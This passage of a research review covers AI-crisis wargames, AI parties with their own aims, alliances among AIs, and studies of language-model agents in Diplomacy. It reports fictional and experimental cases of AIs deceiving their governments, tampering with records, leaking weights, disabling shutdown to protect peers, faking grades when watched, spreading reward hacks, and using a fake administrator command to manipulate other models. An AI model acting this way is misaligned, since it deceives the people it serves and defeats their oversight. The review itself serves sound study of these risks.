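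The timing depended more on the players' choices. Governments could have tried to take control earlier, but they usually waited until the race was nearly over. By then, American companies had gained enough wealth and soft power to resist a takeover. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that real governments examine the option early so that they do not have to improvise in a crisis.

The designers also built some of the governments' slowness into the game by having companies race ahead and create problems for governments, unless the governments regulated early or invested in foresight. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

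### Attacks on the leader

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from building a top-level system. Axios also describes such attacks and reports that the game's developers have become more concerned about them. Many attacks were cyberattacks, but some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to seize its chip factories. Such disruptions slowed American companies but didn't stop them.

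A common trigger late in the game was one bloc leading in research while the other led in cyber power. The second bloc could then steal the first bloc's research on the final turn and catch up immediately. A government and its companies could use an action to pool their cyber power for defense, but the attackers could still get in with a lucky roll.

The motive comes from the commitment problem that Fearon described, because the leader may gain lasting dominance on the next turn. The facilitators came to believe that both sides would need an advance guarantee that their systems of government would survive, whoever won. They acknowledge that such a guarantee would be hard to enforce once one side had won.

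Attacking is more tempting at the end of the game because no one can retaliate after the last turn, whereas a real government would have to live with the results of a war. The victory conditions also encourage teams to see the race as a contest, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. But these rules did not always lead to attacks. When a theft suddenly changed the balance between the blocs, they sometimes opened negotiations, and sometimes neither reacted and both went on to deploy their systems.

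### Slowdown agreements and the decision to wait

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop top-level AI jointly. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the two governments usually failed to agree on terms. When they did sign an agreement, at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually defected.

The defection check may encourage cheating because the facilitator asks each party in private whether it will comply, which suggests the option to players who might not have thought of it. Players also have little time left to punish a cheat, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated race when AGI is close. Since the check is optional, comparing games with and without it could show how much difference it makes, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

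Players could have made cheating harder by investing in verification, but teams rarely gave priority to measures such as audits of the companies. The facilitators found that the best outcomes came from recognizing the danger early, building trust over years and then signing a treaty with strong verification. Pausing before the highest level to leave time for safety checks also often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators consider such caution less realistic. Even a treaty that everyone kept usually ended in a roll of the dice, because the safety problem might still not have been solved.

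The players' decisions about deployment are harder to attribute to the rules. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave a team that had finished a top-level system the option to delay deploying it. No team delayed because of safety concerns, even though many players came from backgrounds where people take those concerns seriously.

Waiting would have reduced the danger even if others went ahead, because each deployed system has its own safety roll. Suppose three teams are ready and each system has an 80% chance of being safe. The chance that every deployed system is safe is 51% if all three teams deploy and 64% if one waits.

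The victory conditions still give teams a reason to deploy, and a bad roll has no consequences for the players outside the game. Real executives would have their companies' profits and their own lives at stake, and these two concerns could push them in opposite directions.

### RAND's exercises: one government at the table

In most of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, the participants all play US officials. Typically, ten to 16 people spend two hours as the president's senior security officials, responding to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They read intelligence reports, debate what to recommend, then receive more news, usually worse, and debate again. China, the AI companies and America's allies appear only in the briefings, so they cannot refuse an offer or break a promise. The exercises therefore test coordination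 within one side more than rivalry between sides.

RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 about a period in which technical control, economic stability and public trust might all collapse. The games used five scenarios, ranging from a surprise cyberattack to energy politics on the Korean Peninsula. RAND also reports on 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios, and seven more that dealt with unrest in the US. Some games may count toward more than one of RAND's reports because the scenarios overlap.

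*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which provide the clearest finding about alliances. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players had to decide how to treat China before they knew whether it was an enemy.

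| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do about China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter further action, for example near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Include China in a broad international coalition |
| An AI system out of control | Work with China quickly to lock down networks |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the US could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. If the US had begun to mobilize against China, it would then need help from the country it had just threatened. A shared threat can unite rivals only if they know what the threat is. The players looked first for steps that would help in every case, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting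 military communications.

Players can know where a danger comes from and still disagree about whom to work with. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a game in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year. A leading American company then says that its own system has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's program or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All the players were on the same side and had read the same briefing, so a government may have to settle a dispute among its own officials before it can choose its partners.

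The RAND players repeatedly discussed how much the government depended on companies. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they wanted to shut down the machines at risk, but they doubted the government could and did not know how to coordinate with the many firms, some of them abroad, that make and operate the machines. Most people who could analyze a rogue AI system also work for private companies, so some players suggested an arrangement for calling on AI developers at short notice. In the Two Moonshots runs, players discussed offering developers capital, easier access to energy and even classified data. They also wanted a way to verify the company's claim to have reached AGI.

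Other players saw the companies as a potential threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games run between April 2025 and May 2026. In these games, players repeatedly warned that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and influence politics in their favor. The report recommends that governments prepare plans for dealing with dominant companies, from sharing information to intervening in an emergency.

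Nobody played a company in the Robot Insurgency runs, so players could plan a partnership with one without finding out what they would have to give in return. In Intelligence Rising, the company could demand lighter regulation, agree to cooperate and then secretly do something else.

RAND's dedicated notetakers record each discussion as it happens, which avoids one weakness of the Intelligence Rising study. But RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans the players would want, so it is unsurprising that every report lists missing ones. The specific gaps are more informative than the existence of a list, especially when different groups name the same gap. The groups also varied a lot in makeup. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run.

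In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI, and physical attacks on AI facilities follow. The report concludes that the US and its allies could respond better if they identified the attacker and acted together, but that they lack the means to do so. Within the US, state and local officials might face the attacks first without a clear way to communicate with federal agencies.

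All the players in the Societal Warfare games were American officials. They could agree that the US needed its allies, but no one represented the allies to say what they would want in return. To study relations between states, RAND built a separate game about how national leaders might act while AGI spreads through their economies and armed forces. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes that game.

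## What changes when AI systems are players with aims of their own?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, AI agents carry out the attack, but nobody plays them, so players can't ask what they want or offer them a deal. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, runs tabletop exercises in which someone plays the AI. Players go through a scenario like *AI 2027* in roles such as the US president, China or the head of an AI company, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the Project's advertisement for a software developer. The Project wants to build an online version in which language models could play the other characters.

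In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one exercise. A dozen people took part, including one as president, one as chief of staff and one representing the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its own successors. Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

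### Where an AI party's aims come from

Someone who plays a government can draw on decades of its speeches and decisions, but an AI system more capable than any yet built has no such record, so the designers have to supply its aims. The Project does this partly by chance. Adler rolled dice and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity. Other rolls can produce an aligned AI, which has the aims its developers intended, or one with a mixture of aims.

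The draw strongly affects who sides with whom. In one game, as a player recalls it, the American AI was broadly aligned but distrusted the Trump administration, which had taken over its developer. It was willing to sabotage Chinese projects, but it would not help build better systems until people it trusted were in charge. In another game all the AIs were misaligned, but they did what a cautious government would have asked and refused to build more powerful successors, because they did not expect to be able to control them.

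The other players have to infer the AI's aims from its behavior. In a third game, an aligned American AI kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. This horrified the other players on its side, who assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, the person playing the AI explained that it had been trying to smooth the transition to advanced AI.

Because the AI's aims are set by chance, how often it takes over depends heavily on the odds the designers choose. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over in 80% of games and an aligned one in 10%. If the AI is misaligned in half the games, it will take over in 45% of all games. If it is misaligned in a fifth, it will take over in 24%, even though the players are just as competent.

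### One party or many

A developer may run hundreds of thousands of copies of one model. The copies have the same weights (the numbers that training produces) but can have different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). They count as one party if they would pursue the same ends without having to bargain with each other.

In an online argument after one of the Project's games, a reader expected there to be thousands or millions of separate AIs with equal intelligence and different goals. In this view, a handful of AI parties would be far too few, because an AI's goals come mostly from its instructions and the developer's training only sets limits on them.

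Someone involved in the game replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The copies in the leading company's data centers had nearly identical instructions. They made up 20% of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. There were many small factions, but the top five controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. This person concluded that a game needs one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that can cause trouble or raise the alarm, but conceded that the public's AIs might have changed the outcome if there had been a pause.

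The reply is persuasive about power, but it depends on the copies of the leading company's AI staying united. During a power struggle inside an American company in the same game, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt. The AI player also had AIs with different prompts come into conflict. For example, one company's AI might have 50% of the world's computing power and a rival's 30%. If the first company's managers and the government each took control of half its AI's copies, each would have 25%, and the rival's AI would be the largest faction.

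In the Project's scenario of competing superhuman AIs, OpenBrain locks the memory shared by the copies of Agent-4 so that they cannot use it to coordinate in secret. A designer who treats all the copies as one party assumes either that such measures fail or that the copies will act alike without communicating.

### Computing power and promises

Computing capacity determines how many copies of an AI can run and how quickly they can develop a successor. It can also change which countries matter. In the game with the power struggle, missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's computing capacity, making Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. If the world has 100 units of capacity and the factories add 3 a month, a strike that destroys 70 units raises their monthly addition from 3% of existing capacity to 10%.

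An AI player usually depends on computers that belong to somebody else, which gives it a reason to look for human allies. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 considers escaping on its own but sees that it would have little computing power and no powerful friends. When it later offers its services to dozens of governments, the US counters by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors search their large data centers for Agent-4. The closest US allies would also get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they would rather run Agent-4 on their own machines than depend on the US.

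Agent-4 promises these governments that they can switch it off if it stops serving them. But it has already leaked its weights across the internet, so a government that switched it off would deprive it of only one host. Agent-4 therefore has less reason to keep its promise than a human ally who could lose everything by breaking one. The governments would have to act together to make the threat of shutdown effective, and many of them barely speak to each other.

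Promises to an AI are also hard to believe. A government might offer to keep a system running in return for its help, then shut it down once a better system was available. States face the same commitment problem with each other, but an AI has no court or army of its own to enforce a promise unless it acquires one.

### Two games, two results

A participant in two of the exercises has described how differently they ended. Each was a single game, and the description is one player's.

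The first game resembled Plan A, the course the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The US president was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects a real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause. The pause held, and the humans won easily. China tried to make a counterproposal, but even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to support it against the US.

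In the second game, China was the competent and cautious party, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human parties behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China could not persuade the US to make a deal, and the AIs won easily.

The difference fits a simple bargaining calculation. Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 100, and a joint pause would make the AI safe. The US is sure to beat China but sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI, so racing is worth 90 to it, and it will give China at most 10 for a pause. If it sees a 40% chance, it will give up to 40, and if it sees no danger, it will give nothing. China would get nothing by losing the race, so it will accept almost any offer. The amount China can get therefore depends on how much danger the Americans see, and in the second game they did not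 care about the danger.

China also had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. One person involved thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal.

The AIs won by advising people. Once AIs passed a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used every human conflict to advance their own aims. They sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests were mainly for flagrant misconduct, which these AIs would have avoided anyway.

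How much the AI could achieve through persuasion was a judgment made during play, and the player doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games. The AI's aims may also have differed between the two games. Each game was run only once, so nobody can separate the effect of which state was cautious from the effects of the draw, the players and the facilitator's rulings.

The Project does not expect Plan A to happen by default and puts the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to an interview with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, but each government would still guard against the other's spies. If the deal collapses, the plan calls for destroying the data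 centers built after it was made, so that neither side could race faster than before.

In the scenario of competing AIs, a few months of upheaval are followed by a grand treaty. Kokotajlo comments that this seems too fast and too optimistic to him, but he takes it seriously because such things happen quite often in the exercises.

### Would AI systems side with each other?

That scenario contains the most detailed argument for an alliance among AIs. Agent-4 helps improve DeepCent's system, which is then called Deep-2. Both AIs are misaligned, and each expects to end up powerless against the US if it acts alone. They arm themselves through the countries that rely on them, then contact Elara-3, an aligned American AI. The three agree on how to divide outer space and have their governments sign a treaty that temporarily halts AI development.

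| AI system | Main hosts | Whose aims it serves | Share of space | What it tells its hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | China | Its own | 50% | Only the treaty |
| Agent-4 | Over a dozen other countries | Its own | 25% | Only the treaty |
| Elara-3 | The US | Those of the US and its allies | 25% | The whole deal |

The division is surprising because a month earlier the two misaligned AIs had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. If Elara-3 wanted only the largest expected share for its side, it would prefer a 90% chance of winning a war to a guaranteed 25%, unless the war destroyed more than 72% of what the winner would get. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts the 25% because it hates death and destruction and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small share than risk everything. Caring about people therefore makes Elara-3 easier to threaten with their deaths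 than the other two AIs, which care much less about death or destruction.

AIs might also be better than states at making binding agreements, because they may be able to build an enforcer they all trust, which states have never managed to do. At first, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither can seize power alone. The larger deal needs a stronger guarantee, so the three AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's chips and enforce both the treaty and their secret division of space.

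But to build one, the AIs must be able to give a more powerful system exactly the aims they want. Human developers cannot reliably do this, and even in the scenario the AIs are not entirely sure they have succeeded. The misaligned AIs that refused to build successors in the tabletop game had the same doubt. If alignment remains hard for AIs, their promises to each other may be no more reliable than promises between states.

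An AI can also side with humans against another AI. Elara-3 is loyal to the US throughout and does its best to expose Agent-4 when the government has the two test each other. The scenario's author expects an aligned AI to benefit from human support and from having the truth on its side. Its misaligned rivals have the advantage of being able to cause harm and act without asking permission.

Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that two highly intelligent AIs that both want an agreement can still fail to reach one because they favor different agreements. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments dreaded nuclear war and still came close to starting one.

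Suppose an AI from State A and an AI from State B must each choose a rule for dividing a resource. State A has more computing power, so its AI wants shares in proportion to computing power, while State B's AI wants equal shares. If they choose different rules, they fight and get nothing.

| | B's AI chooses proportional | B's AI chooses equal |
|---|---|---|
| **A's AI chooses proportional** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
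| **A's AI chooses equal** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either rule would be an equilibrium if both AIs chose it, but each wants the other to give way. If they must choose at the same time, there is also an equilibrium in which each insists on its favorite rule 60% of the time. They then agree only 48% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both chose the other's favorite. Greater intelligence does not remove the problem, because each is already doing as well as it can given how the other plays.

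An AI might refuse an unfair offer even when it knows war will follow, because a reputation for accepting such offers would invite more of them. Torges suggests that AIs could acquire this habit in training or by imitating people. AIs could also disagree about facts. If one considers its threat credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, neither backs down.

Similar training would help, because systems tend to do well against opponents like those they faced in training. Torges compares differently trained systems to people from different cultures. In experiments where one person offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses, Western students offered 42–48% on average. Across 15 small-scale societies, the averages ranged from 25% to 57%. He adds that even the same training procedure can produce incompatible bargaining habits, because each run starts from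 different random numbers.

Shared training is therefore a weak reason to expect an alliance, and different owners and instructions make one less likely. A common danger is a stronger reason, for AIs as for states. Agent-4 and Deep-2 work together because each would lose on its own, and one of them would need the other much less if its position were secure.

### What experiments show about AI agents and their peers

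Some current models protect other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a task that conflicted with another model's survival. The models had information about their past interactions with this peer, but no instruction to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, for example by deliberately introducing errors, disabling the shutdown process or copying the peer's weights to another server. They did this even for peers they identified as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%.

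Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the models inferred their relationship with the peer from documents they came across during the task. The researchers suggested to Fortune that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity".

A replication makes solidarity among AI systems look less likely. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* confirmed the effect in five of the models, then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might be fired. The models' behavior did not differ significantly between the AI and human cases. If models protect AI and human colleagues alike, the experiment gives little reason to expect them to form a bloc against humans.

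Agents can also influence each other without protecting anyone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code just to get past the test, but agents could report the fault. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

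Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. He planted one cheater in each network. Within four rounds, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

No agent promised another anything or gave up anything for a partner, although from outside this could look like a growing coalition of cheaters. The agents seem to have learned from the record how to pass and that cheating was allowed. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat with no name on it, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Adding that the cheat came from an accepted teammate made no difference. Whether the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat made no difference either, though both would have mattered if the agents had been acting out of loyalty to the cheater.

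The spread of cheating was also easier to stop than an alliance should be. Members of an alliance gain from staying in it, so a reminder of the rules would not be enough to make them leave. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

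The habit did not always last either. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents who had seen no earlier cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat accepted, so not all AI systems have this tendency.

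In a real incident in 2026, OpenAI agents used message boards to share ways of cheating on a task, and some took part in a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the boards unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research thinks some may have found them by accident, and that training agents to work with peers may teach them to go along with misaligned peers and copy them. One agent's reasoning mentions an assignment in a shared effort, which suggests the agents had formed a coalition, at least for that task. An alliance would also need promises about later behavior.

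### When an AI negotiates for a government

The secret deal also shows the risk of letting an AI negotiate for a state. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, but Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their governments about the treaty and not about the division of space, and those governments sign. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership discovers decades later that its AI had betrayed it.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee that AI negotiators will serve the states they represent. Suppose two states could divide gains worth 100 by making a deal, and would get 30 each without one. Their AI negotiators could present a deal worth 35 to each state and keep the remaining 30 for their own purposes. Both governments would approve it, since 35 is more than 30. A veto protects a state only from deals it can see are worse than no deal, and the state may be relying on the AI's estimate of what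 it would get without a deal.

Two governments that use the same model may in effect be a single party in a negotiation. If one AI with its own aims advised both L and G in the earlier three-party game, R could no longer bargain with each of them separately, and L and G might not know that they had become a bloc. This is another reason it matters whether copies of a model count as one party.

A government could ask a second AI to check the first. In the scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for a week, but Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and human experts find the results ambiguous. The second AI might also protect the first. In the peer-preservation experiments, according to Fortune, models pretended to grade their peers accurately when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought no one was.

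An AI adviser can also change whom it serves. In the game that the AIs won, they could persuade people to rewrite the document on how the systems should behave to reflect the AIs' own values. An AI that faithfully followed the new version would no longer be serving the people who wrote the original.

Torges argues that even a completely loyal AI negotiator may fail to reach a deal, and that governments and developers cannot safely leave this problem to future AIs. The AIs would first have to agree on how to settle it, and each method would favor one of them. Today's developers are better placed to agree because they don't yet know which arrangement would favor them. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways or build a single system together. Torges expects them to agree most easily when one developer is clearly ahead and the other can adapt to its choice. In a close race,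 each may commit to a design before it sees the other's.

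## Can AI agents learn to make, keep and break alliances?

An AI system that negotiated for a government, or made a deal with another AI, would have to choose partners, judge whether they would keep their promises, and decide whether to keep its own. Researchers have mostly tested these skills in Diplomacy, a board game about Europe's great powers in the years around the First World War. They have been writing programs to play it since the 1980s.

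### Why Diplomacy became the main test

Seven players each lead one country. The map has 34 supply centers, each of which lets its owner keep one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. That unit can belong to another player, which gives everyone a reason to look for allies.

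Before each move, the players talk in private. They can promise each other anything, but no rule makes them keep a promise. They then reveal their orders at the same time. The survivors may settle for a draw, but only one player can win outright, so allies know they may eventually have to turn on each other.

Diplomacy therefore tests private deals, unenforced promises and the choice of partners together, which the two-player games described earlier cannot do. It is also far too large to solve by listing every possibility. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, estimate that a turn has 10²¹ or more possible actions, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. But Diplomacy is zero-sum, so it leaves out the shared danger that might keep rivals allied in an AI crisis.

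In a simpler version of Diplomacy, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. Much of the early research used this version, and some research still does. For example, *DipLLM* (2025) trained a small language model to play it. Success in this version is weak evidence that an agent can negotiate.

### Learning to ally, and to punish betrayal

AI agents often learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that bring rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* why agents that each learn this way on their own may never form an alliance.

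In one of their games, three players each pick one of two colors. If all three match, each gets a third of the prize. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two share the prize. The table shows what two of the players, A and B, get if the third always picks red, with A's share first.

| | B picks red | B picks blue |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks red** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
| **A picks blue** | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

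A and B would do best as a pair if both picked blue, which would leave the third player with nothing. But A never does worse by picking red, and does better whenever B might pick red too. The same is true for B. Unless both start out always picking blue, they learn to pick red and get a third each.

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games at random and found that 54% contained a dilemma in which two players would gain by cooperating, but greed or fear discourages them from doing so. To address this, they let agents sign contracts about their next actions. If two players can both commit to cooperating, neither risks being the only one to do so. In a simple model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than agents without them.

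Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind applied this idea to Diplomacy. They started with agents that had learned the version without negotiation, then let pairs of them make agreements about the next turn. Each agent simulated the possible results of different deals and looked for one that balanced the gains to both sides. When agreements were binding, agents that could settle the details of each other's moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Simple promises not to attack helped less, raising the number of wins by up to 56%.

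The researchers then allowed agents to break their agreements. Even simple cheats won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. But when most agents retaliated against any agent that broke an agreement, the simple cheats won less often than the honest agents. A cheat that adapted to this retaliation learned to break its agreements very rarely.

Retaliation did not fully solve the problem. The adapted cheat still had a slight advantage, and agents that punished others also hurt themselves. If those agents had kept learning, some might have stopped punishing. Treaty members face the same temptation when trade penalties hurt their own economies.

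These agents exchanged formal proposals, not sentences. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first AI agent to play the full game of Diplomacy with people at a human level. It combined a language model, trained on people's games, with a separate system for planning moves. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, one of its developers, noticed that Cicero would go silent toward a player it was about to betray. Silence let it avoid a lie that could make players trust it less later.

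Cicero's success at Diplomacy is weaker evidence of diplomatic skill than it seems, because an agent that plans its moves well enough can win without being unusually good at forming alliances. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, reported in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication.

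### General-purpose language models at the table

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models play Diplomacy without special training. In *SPIN-Bench* (March 2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal version of the game that had no opponents. Five months later, Duffy and colleagues got much smaller models to play complete games with negotiation, partly by giving them a more useful description of the board, which listed each unit's legal moves and the nearest enemies and supply centers.

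In their main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. The researchers also examined whether four of the models kept their promises. For each of the four, one language model picked out the promises France had made in eight games, and another checked them against France's next orders. The table gives the share of promises broken.

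| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, partly because they made different kinds of promises. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join an attack, and every model usually broke promises of that kind. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, it would have broken about 40%.

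Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most and broke those, but some of the broken promises were probably just mistakes. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas helping an ally requires a correct order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Mistakes also let a partner down, but retaliation can only discourage deliberate betrayals.

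As they gained supply centers, all the models except Claude Opus 4 increasingly described the other players as enemies.

Alliances may also have held back o3, the strongest model. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not negotiate but by only 0.65 points when they could, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Other players had stayed friendly to o3 even when its army was large, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. But the scores are equally consistent with Kimi-K2 gaining more from negotiation than o3 did.

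In a separate experiment, all the other countries considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The largest shifts came when Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command into its messages and some of the other players obeyed it. This trick would not work on a human diplomat. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the targets, so stronger models may be harder to fool.

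Language models also negotiate differently from people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines thousands of games between people. Players who discussed specific moves and built rapport tended to gain more supply centers, although good players may just do more of both. The researchers then had three language models answer messages from 1,000 negotiations. All three fell short of people in reassuring their partners and sharing personal thoughts. Further training on successful human messages made the models' style more human, but the researchers did not test whether it helped the models win.

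### An alliance as a set of separate agreements

The theories of coalitions described earlier put each party in one group at a time, but a Diplomacy player can cooperate with England in the north and Germany in the east, and make both a promise that it can keep for only one. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore represent alliances as a graph. Each player is a point and each agreement is a line between two points, so two players can have several lines between them.

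An agreement specifies one unit from each side and what each unit will do next. The coalitions in a given turn consist of the agreements that both sides keep. To predict which ones these will be, the method scores each agreement from both players' points of view:

player's score = value of the agreement to the player × player's belief that the other will keep it

It then multiplies the two players' scores, so an agreement scores high only if both sides value it and trust each other to keep it.

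Suppose France has an army in Picardy and has made two agreements about it. England has promised its fleet's support for the army's move into Belgium. Germany has promised to keep its own army in Munich if the French army stays in Picardy. France can keep only one of these agreements. The numbers below are invented.

| | With England: take Belgium | With Germany: stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Value to France | 0.6 | 0.4 |
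| France's belief that the partner will keep it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **France's score** | **0.30** | **0.36** |
| Value to the partner | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Partner's belief that France will keep it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Partner's score** | **0.27** | **0.30** |
| **Combined score** | **0.081** | **0.108** |

Belgium is worth more to France, but France doubts that England will help. The agreement with Germany therefore scores higher, and the method predicts that the French army will stay put. If England could raise France's confidence from 0.5 to above two thirds, the prediction would change. The combined scores are useful for ranking agreements, but they are not probabilities, so a score of 0.108 does not mean that an agreement has an 11% chance of surviving.

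Kulkarni and colleagues estimate the numbers with parts of Cicero. One part estimates how good a player's position would be if both sides kept the agreement. Another predicts the two players' moves from their conversation, and these predictions are used as each player's belief about the other. This part is given only that conversation because France, for example, does not know what Germany has been telling Russia.

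The researchers applied the method to 140 online games between people. Finding the agreements was the hardest part. When they checked the results by hand, 63% of the agreements the method had found were real, and it had missed about half of the real ones. Asking GPT-4o to find them directly worked considerably worse. In the games the researchers had not labeled by hand, the method found 11,008 agreements, of which players kept 8,344, or 76%. The language models kept a smaller share, but the two studies counted promises differently.

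To test the scores, the researchers compared each agreement with alternative orders for the same units. Among the 7,434 agreements the method had found, 74% of those that players kept ranked first, compared with only 26% of those they broke. Ranking only by what a player stood to gain, without considering how far the players could trust each other, hardly distinguished the agreements that were kept from those that were broken.

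The formula leaves out how much damage a betrayal would do. France needs to be much more confident that England will help when it could lose Paris than when it could lose only a turn, but the score would be the same in both cases. The method also covers only one-turn agreements between two players, so it describes coalitions for a single move better than lasting alliances. It requires access to every private conversation and data from thousands of earlier games, and nobody has comparable records of secret talks between governments and AI developers.

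### Consistent preferences and stable groups

Agents have to settle on partners before they can keep an alliance. The experiment by Guo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tested this step without promises or negotiation. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, had to sort themselves into groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, one agent could move to another group or leave to work alone. The process ended when no agent would move, or after 30 rounds.

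Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. Three of the conditions differed in how the prompt asked an agent to choose between groups. Consistency is how often an agent gave the same answer when asked again to compare the same two groups.

| What the prompt asked for | Episodes with a stable result | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | 41.8% | 0.64 |
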